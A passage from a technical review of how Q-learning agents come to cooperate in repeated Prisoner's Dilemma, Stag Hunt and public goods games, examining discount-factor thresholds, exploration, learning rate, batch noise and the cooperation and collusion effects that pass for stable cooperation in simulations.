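Cooperation among the Q-learners did not rise sharply at the grim-trigger threshold. With R = 48, the threshold is 0.08, but they cooperated at most 3% of the time at γ = 0.5. With R = 40, they hardly ever cooperated at γ = 0.75, nearly twice the threshold of 0.40. The risk-dominance threshold was closer to the point where cooperation rose, but it was also too low when R = 40.

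Above these values, average cooperation among the low-exploration learners rose fairly gradually, but most individual pairs in the games with R = 32 and R = 40 ended up cooperating either almost always or almost never. For example, at R = 40 and γ = 0.9, average cooperation was 39%, and the standard deviation across pairs was 45 percentage points, close to the 49 points it would have been if every pair had cooperated either always or never. In these games, a higher discount factor mainly increased the share of pairs that learned to cooperate.

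The rise was steeper with high exploration, from 20% to 85% between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95 at R = 40. Four discount factors are too few to tell whether this was a jump or a steep slope.

Kasberger and colleagues conclude that Q-learners cooperate only when grim trigger is an equilibrium. The evidence for this is thin, because only one of the twelve versions, with R = 32 and γ = 0.5, was below the grim-trigger threshold. Cooperation was zero in that version, but it was also zero at R = 32 and γ = 0.75, and at R = 40 and γ = 0.5, where grim trigger is an equilibrium. The experiment does clearly show that having this equilibrium isn't enough for cooperation.

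Pairs that cooperated hardly ever used grim trigger. They mostly learned win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-tat or win-shift-lose-shift. The last of these cooperates only after both players have defected, so two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and cooperate half the time. With low exploration, win-shift-lose-shift was the most common strategy at R = 48 when γ was 0.9 or higher. At γ = 0.95, it became common enough to lower average cooperation from 66% to 60%.

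Win-shift, lose-shift is never an equilibrium when both players use it. After mutual defection, a player could defect again and get 50 instead of R. Both would defect in the next round either way, so the player would lose nothing later. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that the strategy can arise when both agents happen to start cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time, and the payoff R reinforces the choice.

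Win-shift, lose-shift can survive because agents gradually stop exploring, which leaves them with outdated estimates of actions they no longer try. Geng and colleagues proved that learners can't settle on such a policy, but they assumed that the learners keep exploring. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the exploration rate at 5% or more, the strategy became less common but didn't disappear.

They also describe win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium at R = 32 and γ = 0.95, which seems to be a mistake, because defecting gains 18 immediately and the one-round punishment reduces the payoff by only 7. More exploration lowered cooperation there from 38% to 8%, perhaps partly because it taught the agents that defecting earned more. But this can't fully explain the effect of exploration, because more exploration also halved the cooperation rate at R = 40 and γ = 0.9, where win-stay, lose-shift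 is an equilibrium.

People cooperated more than the low-exploration learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. People cooperated 8% of the time even where grim trigger isn't an equilibrium. Only the high-exploration learners cooperated more than people, and only slightly, when γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. People also cooperated differently from the learners. When γ was at least 0.9 and R was at least 40, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their variants made up 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies.

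The human and Q-learner results aren't entirely comparable, because the human figures include rounds in which people were still learning, while the Q-learners had finished training. People also changed partners between games, but the Q-learners kept the same one. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched Q-learners within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% unless γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Grim trigger then became the Q-learners' main cooperative strategy, so its near-absence in the main experiment was partly due to the fixed pairs.

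### A fitted frontier between defection and cooperation

Schaefer tested many more combinations of payoffs and discount factors, and looked for a formula that separates those that lead to cooperation from those that don't. He simulated Q-learners with one round of memory in 150,000 settings, running 100 games per setting and a million rounds per game. The learning rate α and the exploration rate ε stayed constant within each game, at values between 0.01 and 0.1.

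He rescaled the payoffs so that T = 1 and P = 0, and wrote r for the reward and −s for the sucker's payoff. The grim-trigger condition then becomes γ ≥ 1 − r. His formula starts from a population in which some players use grim trigger and the rest always defect, and the more successful strategy spreads. Grim trigger takes over if its initial share is above a tipping point

p = (1 − γ)s/[r − (1 − γ) + (1 − γ)s]

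and defection takes over if the share is lower. Schaefer pictures the tipping point as the top of a hill, with a valley for cooperation on one side and a valley for defection on the other. He found that learners started to adopt cooperative strategies when

depth of cooperation valley / depth of defection valley = K(α) × ε × γ/(1 − γ)

With his definition of the landscape, the left side equals (1 − p)³(1 + p)/[p³(2 − p)], which increases as the tipping point falls. He estimated the factor K(α) from the simulations for each learning rate rather than deriving it from theory, so the formula summarises his results and does not prove where the threshold must be.

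The frontier varies a lot with the learning settings. For the game with R = 40, the formula puts it anywhere from γ ≈ 0.56 to γ ≈ 0.93 across the range of fitted values. The grim-trigger threshold for the same game is 0.40 regardless of the settings.

Schaefer found that the share of cooperative strategies rose abruptly at the frontier when γ there was more than about 0.5 above the classical grim-trigger threshold. When the frontier was closer to that threshold, the share rose gradually and varied more between settings.

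These results depend on how he defines a cooperative outcome. He excludes outcomes in which mutual defection lasts forever once it starts, and those in which one player exploits the other more than half the time. Alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore counts as cooperative, but mutual grim trigger doesn't, even if the players cooperate in every round. He found no similarly clear frontier when he included unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger.

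Schaefer also compared the Q-learners with people in 24 versions of the game from earlier laboratory experiments. The correlation between their cooperation rates was above 0.8. To apply the formula to people, he left out the correction for learning settings, K(α) × ε. This gives frontiers of about 0.86, 0.63 and 0.35 for the three games in the table. In these games, human cooperation rates rise gradually around those values. With R = 40, for example, people cooperated 21% of the time at γ = 0.5, 60% at 0.75 and 80% at 0.9.

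## What decides the outcome above the threshold

Schaefer's picture of two valleys with a hill between them fits most of the games so far. Above the stability threshold there is a valley for cooperation, but the valley for defection usually remains. Without noise, agents settle in whichever valley they start in. Noise can carry them over the hill, and their long-run behaviour then depends on which valley is easier to leave.

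### Where learning starts

Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied the two effects separately in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory. Their ε-greedy agents used Expected SARSA, which values the next state by averaging its Q-values, weighted by the agent's own action probabilities. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. One version of the game had T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, and the other had T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. The second is the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, after dividing all payoffs by four.

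Always defecting is again stable at every discount factor, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable when

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

At ε = 0.1, this gives 0.60 for the first version and 0.31 for the second. Barfuss and Meylahn count only win-stay, lose-shift as robust cooperation, because grim trigger rarely recovers from a mistake.

They then set γ to 0.99, far above both thresholds, and measured how many starting points lead to win-stay, lose-shift. The number depends heavily on the learning rate. At α = 1, an agent with perfect information switches straight to its best reply to the other's current strategy. Two agents with 16 strategies each can start from 256 pairs, and at most four of those (1.6%) lead to mutual win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate.

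With smaller learning rates, 40–50% of 250 random starting tables led there when α and ε were both below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half of the starts ended in permanent defection. The agents had perfect information in every case, so the improvement came from responding to it gradually. One likely reason is that a fast learner can change its action in all four states at once, while a slow learner usually changes one at a time, so the other agent can adjust in between.

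Even at γ = 0.99, noise-free learners reached robust cooperation from at most half of the starting points. Barfuss and Meylahn list a high discount factor among the conditions for cooperation, but they didn't vary γ in the learning experiments. Their evidence for its effect comes from the stability formula.

The payoffs also affect which starting points lead to cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2025), a separate two-player study with the same title as the grid simulations described earlier, followed Q-learners from all 16 combinations of initial preferences. Both agents based their moves on the last move of one of them, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Mutual cooperation had a payoff of 1, and cooperating cost an agent 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The only stable outcome was mutual cooperation at a cost of 0.1 and mutual defection at 0.4. At 0.2 and 0.3, the outcome depended on the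 agents' initial preferences.

### How noise doubled the cooperation rate

Real learners estimate an action's value from a limited number of rounds, so Barfuss and Meylahn replaced the infinite batches of the noise-free equations with finite ones. The main simulations used γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1, α = 0.3, and batches of 4,096 rounds in the first version of the game and 2,048 in the second.

Among 1,000 pairs with random starting tables, the share using win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to over 80%, about twice the maximum without noise. The shares using grim trigger or always defecting rose at first and then fell. Noise therefore moved pairs out of those strategies more often than out of win-stay, lose-shift.

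The effect may be more than a doubling, because the noise-free figure of 40–50% comes from the most favourable learning rates. The noisy agents used α = 0.3, at which most starting points lead to defection in the noise-free equations.

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is harder for noise to disrupt but don't derive this. A rough check is to compare how much better each strategy's prescribed action is than the alternative, since random errors have to overcome that gap before an agent changes its behaviour. In the second version of the game, the gap is 0.25 for always defecting and γ(1 − ε)² − 0.25 for win-stay, lose-shift. Only the second gap grows with γ. These are the smallest gaps at γ = 0.99:

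| Game | Exploration rate | Gap for win-stay, lose-shift | Gap for always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 1.5, S = −0.2** | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| **T = 1.25, S = −0.25** | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

This fits the simulations, in which ε = 0.3 led to little cooperation even though win-stay, lose-shift is still stable there. In the second version, the two gaps are equal at γ = 0.5 when exploration is rare and at about 0.62 when ε = 0.1. These values almost match Meylahn and Schäfer's thresholds of 0.5 and 0.63, above which agents spend most of their time cooperating. The comparison is incomplete because it ignores how noisy the estimates are under each strategy, but it shows how a higher discount factor can favour cooperation even once cooperation is stable.

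Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the simulations with other learning rates, exploration rates and batch sizes. In a large proportion of these settings, nearly all pairs used win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds. Very low exploration slowed learning. Higher learning rates sped learning up but sometimes lowered the final level of cooperation.

Their main caveat is this trade-off between how much agents eventually cooperate and how long they take to do so. Ordinary learners, which updated after every round, also ended up cooperating almost always in one set of runs, but only after on the order of a million rounds. Batch learners needed on the order of 100,000. Both are far more rounds than two people or firms are likely to play. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that an early study by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation partly because its runs were too short.

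### How long agents stay trapped

Geng and colleagues worked out how large this noise is and how quickly it lets agents escape. If an agent updates from a batch of B samples, the variance of the change in one Q-value is approximately

α²v/(Bπ)

where v is the variance of the error in a single sample and π is the share of samples in which the agent takes that action in that state. The typical size of the noise is therefore proportional to α/√B. A batch four times as large halves it. The estimates of rarely tried actions are the noisiest, because few samples contribute to them.

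They calculated escape times for a simple case, the one-shot Stag Hunt, where R > T > P > S. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable if exploration is rare. Consider an agent's Q-value for cooperating minus its Q-value for defecting. Learning pulls this difference towards a positive value if the agents mostly cooperate and towards a negative value if they mostly defect. For an agent to switch, noise has to push the difference past zero against that pull.

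If G is the distance to zero and σ measures the noise, the average time to escape grows roughly as

exp[BG²/(ασ²)]

With rare exploration, the two quantities are:

| Agents are currently | Distance to cross, G | Noise, σ |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperating** | R − T | T − P |
| **Defecting** | P − S | R − S |

The noise comes mostly from the action that agents rarely try. For defectors, that action is cooperation, which usually yields S but yields R when the other agent also cooperates. For cooperators, it is defection, which usually yields T but occasionally P. Since R − S is always larger than T − P in this game, noise disturbs defectors more than cooperators.

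Agents spend more time cooperating than defecting in the long run if G/σ is larger for cooperation than for defection. Geng and colleagues give the simpler condition R + S > T + P, which means that cooperating is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, defecting is the better reply to such a partner, but G/σ is 1 for cooperation and 0.5 for defection, so agents still spend more time cooperating.

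Their simulations used R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, with α and ε both at 0.1, and all agents started by defecting. Agents with small batches quickly switched to cooperation, while those with large batches kept defecting. For these settings, the formula implies that adding ten samples to a batch makes the average time to escape defection over 100 times longer. Agents escape from cooperation much less often than from defection. With a large enough batch, they may not reach the outcome that the long-run calculation favours in any run of realistic length.

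The discount factor cancels out of these formulas because the Stag Hunt has only one state. The analysis therefore explains how noise affects which of two stable outcomes is selected, but it doesn't give a threshold for γ that decides the selection. Geng and colleagues don't extend it to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where γ would change how far noise has to push the agents to switch them from one outcome to the other.

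Batch size also had a less regular effect in that game. Barfuss and Meylahn tried batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and found no consistent pattern, although 3,000 to 5,000 worked well when α and ε were 0.1 or 0.2. Larger batches reduce the noise in each update, but because the runs they compared were equally long, larger batches also left fewer updates in which to learn. In two million rounds, an agent with batches of 10,000 makes only 200 updates, while one with batches of 1,000 makes 2,000. Small batches can also make agents stop cooperating.

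### Learning rate and discount factor together

Several simulation studies have varied the learning rate α and the discount factor γ together and mapped where agents cooperate. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) maps this for two Q-learners that remember one round. Mutual cooperation paid 1, mutual defection paid 0, defecting against a cooperator paid 1.2, and cooperating against a defector paid −0.2. The final exploration rate was 0.01, and each point on the map is an average of 50 runs.

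The agents' behavior fell into three regions, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor. With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, both agents used win-stay, lose-shift and mostly cooperated. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, they almost always defected. When both parameters were low, they cooperated at a moderate rate.

At the edge of the high-cooperation region, one agent often exploited the other for a while. The exploited agent kept cooperating after the other's defection instead of retaliating, which made further defection pay. Ding and colleagues describe such tolerance as an early sign that cooperation is about to break down. They derived the edge by assuming that this pattern competes with win-stay, lose-shift there. For a cost of cooperating c, which is 0.2 here, high cooperation requires

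α < c/(1 + c − γ²)

The same formula gives the discount factor needed at each learning rate:

| Learning rate | High cooperation needs γ above |
|---|---|
| **0.2 or less** | about 0.5 |
| **0.3** | 0.73 |
| **0.5** | 0.89 |
| **0.7** | 0.96 |
| **0.9** | 0.99 |

The value in the first row comes from a second condition, under which an exploited agent does better by retaliating than by tolerating. Ding and colleagues' printed formula for this condition gives γ ≈ 0.48. Equating the two Q-values they compare gives 0.57, so the formula seems to contain an algebra mistake. They report that their predicted edges match the simulations well.

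Win-stay, lose-shift is stable in this game from γ = 0.2 upwards when exploration is rare. The selection threshold is more than twice that value for slow learners and almost five times that value for the fastest.

The moderate cooperation at low α and low γ is probably a by-product of slow learning rather than a response to future rewards. A discount factor of γ = 0.1 is below even the grim-trigger threshold of 0.17, so no strategy can sustain cooperation in every round. The agents in this region often switched between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

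Other maps from related studies show the same broad pattern of more cooperation with slow learning and a high discount factor. The two-player *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* used the same payoffs but let each agent see only one move from the last round. There were three versions:

| What the agents see | Result |
|---|---|
| **Each sees the other's last move** | No cooperation at any α or γ |
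| **Each sees its own last move** | About 80% cooperation at low α and high γ |
| **Both see the same agent's last move** | Similar cooperation over a wider area; a moderate γ is enough if α is low |

The first result fits the earlier finding that tit-for-tat isn't stable. The other two are harder to reconcile with the theory, because mutual cooperation fails the stability test in both cases. An agent that sees only its own last move can't respond to what the other agent just did, so a fixed policy gives the other agent no reason to cooperate at any discount factor. When both agents see the same agent's move, only that agent's defections can trigger a response, so the other can defect without punishment.

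The simulated agents can still respond slowly, by changing their Q-values after repeated losses. In the third version, one agent exploited the other until the exploited agent began to defect, and cooperation later broke down and recovered. High average cooperation on one of these maps is not evidence that agents have crossed a stability threshold, because the average can include cooperation that lasts a long time but eventually collapses.

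In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each agent's reputation rose when it cooperated and fell when it defected. Cooperation emerged only when the learning rate α was low and the discount factor γ was high, and not even moderate cooperation appeared at low γ. They suggest that fast learners overwrite what they have learned from past cooperation and settle too early on actions with a high immediate payoff.

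However, reputation changes the rewards in this model. The higher the reputation of an agent's neighbours, the more weight its learning reward gives to their average payoff instead of its own. At the payoffs used for the map, cooperating gives a higher immediate reward once the neighbours' average reputation passes about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, so agents above that level no longer face a dilemma. The discount factor may matter mostly for whether agents build up those reputations in the first place.

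Starting conditions mattered here too. When the cost of cooperating was 0.47, some random starts led to complete defection and others to about 80% cooperation. At slightly lower costs, cooperation sometimes fell almost to zero and then recovered after about 100,000 steps, as clusters of cooperators with good reputations grew.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for public goods games, where cooperation was strongest among agents that learned slowly and valued the future. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be, because Li Chen and Jiqiang Zhang co-authored the review and all three mapping studies. The three maps also use the same form of payoffs and an exploration rate of 0.01. Barfuss and Meylahn's noise-free results provide more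 independent evidence that slow learning favours cooperation.

Slow learning doesn't always help. In the grid simulations described at the start, a higher learning rate raised peak cooperation among agents with many neighbours. Theory also gives reason to expect mixed results, because a high learning rate can shrink the basin of attraction for cooperation but also increases noise, which helps agents escape from defection. In Geng and colleagues' formula, doubling the learning rate α shortens escape times as much as halving the batch size.

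Exploration also has mixed effects. Ding and colleagues switched it off after 200 million rounds and compared cooperation before and after. For slow learners with γ = 0.9, exploration had raised cooperation when the cost of cooperating was low and reduced it when the cost was higher. It made little difference where one pattern of play already dominated.

### What each setting does to the selection threshold

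None of these studies varied each of the table's five settings separately and measured the effect on the selection threshold. The evidence is strongest for the learning rate and weakest for the choice of algorithm. SARSA was more reliable than actor-critic learning in the 2019 turn-taking game, which suggests that its threshold is lower in that game, but two starting points are too few to generalise from. Barfuss and Meylahn didn't test softmax exploration, so their noise result may not apply to it.

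| Setting | Effect on the discount factor needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting behaviour** | Can decide the outcome at the same γ; an exactly even start can remove the threshold | 2019 turn-taking game; 16 starting combinations in the two-player *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*; random starts in Zhao and colleagues |
| **Higher learning rate** | Usually raises it, from about 0.5 at α = 0.2 to 0.89 at α = 0.5 in one game; more noise can work the other way | Map and formula from Ding and colleagues; noise-free basins from Barfuss and Meylahn |
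| **More exploration** | Raises it when exploration is already high; very little exploration slows the escape from defection | Simulations at γ = 0.99 by Barfuss and Meylahn; Meylahn and Schäfer's formula |
| **Larger batches** | Make the starting point matter more; effect on the threshold itself unmeasured | Stag Hunt analysis by Geng and colleagues; no consistent pattern in Barfuss and Meylahn |
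| **Algorithm** | Possibly lower for SARSA than for actor-critic learning in one game | Two starting points at γ = 0.45 in the 2019 game |

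## When more farsightedness does not help or does harm

In the 2019 turn-taking game, Q-learners and SARSA learners cooperated less as γ approached 1, even though the net gain from cooperating on one's turn keeps growing as γ rises. Barfuss and colleagues report this decline without explaining it, but it follows from how they scaled the rewards. Other researchers have found that cooperation can collapse after millions of rounds, occur without any future incentive, or peak at a middling discount factor. In most of these cases, how the agents learn explains the result better than their incentives do.

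### Choices that drift towards chance

Barfuss and colleagues multiply every reward by 1 − γ and keep the intensity of choice β at 5 for every discount factor. As in a one-state game, this scaling shrinks the gaps between Q-values as γ nears 1, which makes softmax choices more random.

Take agent 1 in state 1, where it is supposed to cooperate. If agent 2 keeps taking turns, cooperating costs agent 1 a reward of 2 now and gains it 8γ/(1 + 0.8γ) later. After scaling, the gap between its two Q-values is

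gap = (1 − γ)[8γ/(1 + 0.8γ) − 2]

The bracket grows with γ, but only to about 2.4, while the factor in front of it goes to zero. The gap peaks at 0.5 when γ = 0.625.

| γ | Net gain from cooperating | Gap between Q-values | Cooperation if the partner's play is fixed | Cooperation if both agents adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 86% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 2.19 | 0.22 | 75% | 46% |
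| 0.99 | 2.42 | 0.02 | 53% | 45% |

The fourth column comes from the formula, which assumes that agent 2 takes turns perfectly. The last column gives a resting point of the SARSA equations, where agent 2's choices become more random too. This makes no visible difference at γ = 0.6 but a large one at γ = 0.9, because a partner that often misses its turn gives agent 1 less reason to cooperate. At γ = 0.99, both agents cooperate about 45% of the time in both states, so they no longer take turns. Their average reward is about 3.65 per step, down from about 4.7 at γ = 0.45.

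The same drift probably explains why cooperation rose gradually near γ = 1 when both agents started at exactly even odds. Those agents mostly defected, so choosing more randomly would make them cooperate more. Actor-critic learners, which have no pull towards random choice, were unaffected.

Keeping β(1 − γ) constant would remove the fall. This would require raising β from 5 at γ = 0.45 to 275 at γ = 0.99. Leaving the factor 1 − γ out of the rewards would also work here. ε-greedy agents would not have the problem, because they ignore the size of the gap. A researcher who raises γ in scaled equations while holding β fixed also lowers β(1 − γ).

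### Cooperation that lasts two million steps

In a one-state game, γ largely cancels out of the batch equations, but not for an ordinary Q-learner, which updates only the action it has just taken. Goll and colleagues worked out what happens then in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their agents have no memory and use softmax choice, and their rewards are not scaled by 1 − γ. On average, one step changes the Q-value of action a by

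απ(a)[R(a) + γ max Q − Q(a)]

The term γ max Q is the same for both actions, but π(a), the probability of choosing the action, now multiplies it. The estimate for an action the agent takes often therefore adjusts quickly to changes, while the estimate for a rarely tried action can stay out of date for a long time.

With β = 1, the resting point stays at about 23% cooperation whatever γ is, because the bracket is zero there for both actions. But γ determines whether the agents settle there. With a learning rate of 0.01, they settle when γ is below about 0.75. Above that value, two agents that start with even slightly different behaviour end up in a permanent cycle. The value of 0.75 is specific to these settings, and Goll and colleagues found that the effect of γ changes with the amount of exploration.

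The cycle works like this at γ = 0.8. Suppose agent 2 defects almost all the time. Agent 1's Q-values then move towards 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and it cooperates about 27% of the time. Against that much cooperation, agent 2's Q-values should be about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, which would make it cooperate about 22% of the time. However, agent 2 cooperates so rarely that its estimate of the value of cooperating stays far below 9.1, so it keeps defecting.

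Eventually the estimate catches up and agent 2 starts to cooperate, which raises agent 1's rewards. Agent 1 defects more often than it cooperates, so its Q-value for defecting rises first, and it almost stops cooperating. Agent 2 now earns less, which quickly lowers its Q-value for defecting but barely affects the one for cooperating, so it cooperates even more. The agents have swapped roles, and the process starts again.

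A high discount factor makes the delays matter more. If an agent's reward changes permanently by 1, the correct Q-values change by 1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0 but 5 at γ = 0.8. The slower estimate then has to change by much more before it is correct.

The agents can spend a long time in what looks like a settled outcome before they start cycling. In one simulated run at γ = 0.8, with initial cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and Q-values near zero, they soon appeared to have learned mutual cooperation and kept it up for about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down, and after another long phase of unequal behaviour they began to cycle. A pair that started at 0.5 and 0.48 skipped the cooperative phase and began to cycle after about 70,000 steps.

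Cooperation lasted so long because the agents rarely defected, and so learned the value of defecting slowly. Under mutual cooperation, the Q-value for cooperating rises towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but an agent that has hardly ever defected may still have an estimate close to 1. With a gap of 14, it defects about once in 1.2 million steps, and each defection moves the estimate only 1% of the way towards 17.

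Other players could exploit such an agent. If its partner switched to defecting every time, the agent would get 0 per round, and its Q-value for cooperating would fall by 0.2% per round. The Q-value would take more than 1,000 rounds to fall from 15 to 1, and the partner would get 5 in nearly all of them.

An experimenter who ran simulations for the same 100,000 steps at every discount factor might mistakenly report a critical discount factor in a game where defecting is always better. At γ = 0, all of Goll and colleagues' simulations settled around the 23% resting point. At γ = 0.8, some pairs that started with low Q-values still appeared to be converging on full cooperation after 100,000 steps. In the noise-free equations at γ = 0.97, a pair that started at 90% cooperation stayed close to full cooperation for longer than any feasible simulation could run.

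The temporary cooperation didn't appear when the Q-values started at 25, the most an agent could earn by getting 5 in every round. Any action then turns out worse than expected, so its Q-value falls and the agent tries the other action, which corrects both estimates early. The cycles still appeared at γ = 0.8, because they come from the uneven updates, not the starting values.

Goll and colleagues expect similar behaviour in games with two states that rarely change, but they didn't test this.

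### Cooperation without a future incentive

Goll and colleagues mention ε-greedy choice as one remedy. It keeps agents trying both actions, so neither action's estimate can stay out of date for millions of steps. The updates are still uneven, though, which can produce another kind of cooperation.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied ε-greedy Q-learners without memory. Two agents each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. An agent that pays in loses 2 − g and gives the other agent g. Apart from the fixed $2, this is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, and keeping the money is always the better choice for the individual agent.

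The agents nevertheless cooperated most of the time unless g was low. In these simulations, γ was 0.9, ε was 0.1, the learning rate was 0.05, and the Q-values started above anything the agents could earn. Cooperation came in irregular cycles:

1. Both agents prefer to cooperate. Each occasionally defects at random and gets a high reward, so its Q-value for defecting slowly rises.
2. One agent's Q-value for defecting overtakes the one for cooperating, and the agent switches. The other now does badly by cooperating and soon switches too.
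3. Mutual defection pays little, so both Q-values for defecting fall quickly. The agents rarely try cooperating, so those Q-values stay close to what mutual cooperation used to pay.
4. Cooperating soon has the higher Q-value again, and both agents go back to it at almost the same time.

These agents can't remember a defection, so they can't punish one, although they appear to punish each other and then make up. Banchio and Mantegazza call the effect spontaneous coupling, because the agents explore independently but their estimates rise and fall together. Both agents return to cooperation before either has cooperated with a defector often enough to learn how bad the result is.

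If each update is very small, the cycles shrink to a single point where the two Q-values are equal. This is the boundary state that Geng and colleagues found in the one-shot donation game, and the two papers give the same condition for it, ε < 1 − √(c/b). With g = 1.8, so that b = 1.8 and c = 0.2, the limit is about 0.67. Researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less, far below that. (One sentence in Banchio and Mantegazza's paper has the condition the wrong way round and requires exploration to be large enough, but their proposition is correct.)

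Geng and colleagues also calculate the share of time for which cooperating is the preferred action:

share = ½ + √[(b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c)] / [2(1 − ε)]

For b = 2 and c = 1, this is 99.5% at ε = 0.01, 94% at ε = 0.1, 83% at ε = 0.2 and 50% at the limit of ε = 0.29. Above the limit, the boundary state no longer exists and the agents learn to defect. Both proofs assume the agents start with identical Q-values. Banchio and Mantegazza report that without this assumption the equations become chaotic, but the agents still cooperate about as much on average.

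Neither formula contains γ. Banchio and Mantegazza also give an example with γ = 0, in which two firms give no weight to later profits. Each firm sets a price of either 0.5 or 2. If both charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Charging 0.5 therefore earns a firm more whatever the other charges. Yet the firms can keep charging 2 if each updates only its value estimate for the price it has just charged, so valuing the future can't be the reason they cooperate.

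Updating all actions equally often fixes this problem. A simulation can do this by calculating what each action would have earned against the other agent's actual move and updating every Q-value in every round. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that such an agent learns the dominant action, the one that is best whatever the others do, as long as every combination of the others' actions keeps occurring. In the pricing example, the firms then always end up charging 0.5.

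Uneven updates might also explain why, in the two-player experiments described earlier, agents that saw only their own last move cooperated about 80% of the time even though mutual cooperation fails the stability test in that setting. But that cooperation depended on γ, so the effect can't be exactly the same.

### When a middling discount factor works best

Two grid studies found that cooperation peaked at an intermediate γ. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 10,000 agents played public goods games with their four nearest neighbours. Each agent could see whether most, half or fewer than half of those neighbours were cooperators. In the standard version of the game, cooperation needed a low learning rate and a high discount factor, as in most other studies.

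The exception was a voluntary version of the game, where an agent could also stay out and receive a fixed payoff of 1. When the factor that multiplied contributions was between about 2.13 and 2.50, cooperation rose with γ up to a point and then fell. Just outside this range, at 2.05 and 2.66, cooperation kept rising with γ.

Surprisingly, making contributions more productive in this range also reduced cooperation and increased defection when γ was 0.9, while about half the agents stayed out. Zheng and colleagues attribute both results to uncertainty. They argue that agents in this range waver between defecting and staying out, which makes their neighbours' future rewards hard to predict, so giving those rewards more weight doesn't help. The Q-value of defecting does overtake that of staying out as contributions become more productive. But the researchers didn't measure how unpredictable the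 rewards were, or vary that unpredictability separately from the payoffs, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

The second study is *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026). Agents on a grid played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator and a defector both get 0 against a defector. Each agent had a reputation between 0 and 100, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. Its learning reward was a weighted average of its payoff and reputation, and its state was its own last move.

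Giving reputation more weight generally increased cooperation, and a higher γ strengthened this effect up to a point. At γ = 0.6, cooperators formed small, broken clusters. At γ = 0.9 the clusters were large and connected, but at γ = 1 they stopped growing. Cooperation was low when γ was very close to 1, even when reputation had a large weight. Du and colleagues suggest that expectations about the distant future then outweigh the immediate advantage that reputation gives cooperators at the edge of a cluster.

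That explanation is hard to reconcile with the rewards. An agent that cooperates once instead of defecting has a reputation two points higher, and it keeps this advantage until its reputation reaches one end of the scale. A more patient agent should value this advantage more, but the agents may not have learned its value. The rewards in this model are not multiplied by 1 − γ, so if an agent keeps repeating one action, that action's Q-value needs roughly 1/[α(1 − γ)] updates to settle. With a learning rate α of 0.1, that is 100 updates at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the Q-value never settles, because the undiscounted sum of rewards has no limit.

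The simulations ran for 100,000 steps at every γ. Much longer runs at γ = 0.99 and 0.999 would show whether cooperation declines at these values or just takes longer to develop. The results at γ = 1 can't be used to determine which, because the agents have no finite return to learn.

Incentives themselves can also set an upper limit on γ, as they do for grim trigger when agents explore. So a fall in cooperation at high γ isn't always caused by a fault in the learning process, but an experimenter should first rule out reward scaling and unfinished learning.

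### Telling stable cooperation from the imitations

Drift towards chance is the easiest of these effects to detect. If agents cooperate in 45% of rounds but defecting has the higher Q-value, they haven't learned to cooperate. Reporting the preferred action alongside the cooperation rate would reveal this, as would repeating the experiment with a higher β.

Temporary cooperation and spontaneous cycles are harder to spot, because in both cases the agents really do prefer to cooperate for long periods. Five checks can help:

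| Check | Stable cooperation | Temporary cooperation with softmax choice | Cycles with ε-greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fix everyone's policy and calculate the return from defecting** | Defecting lowers it | Defecting raises it | Defecting raises it |
| **Plot every Q-value over time** | The gap between actions persists | The estimate for defecting slowly catches up | The two estimates keep crossing |
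| **Start with very high Q-values** | Depends on the game | Prevents it | Helps to produce it |
| **Set γ to 0** | Usually ends it | Ends it | Can leave it in place |
| **Update every action equally often** | Leaves it in place | Ends it | Ends it |

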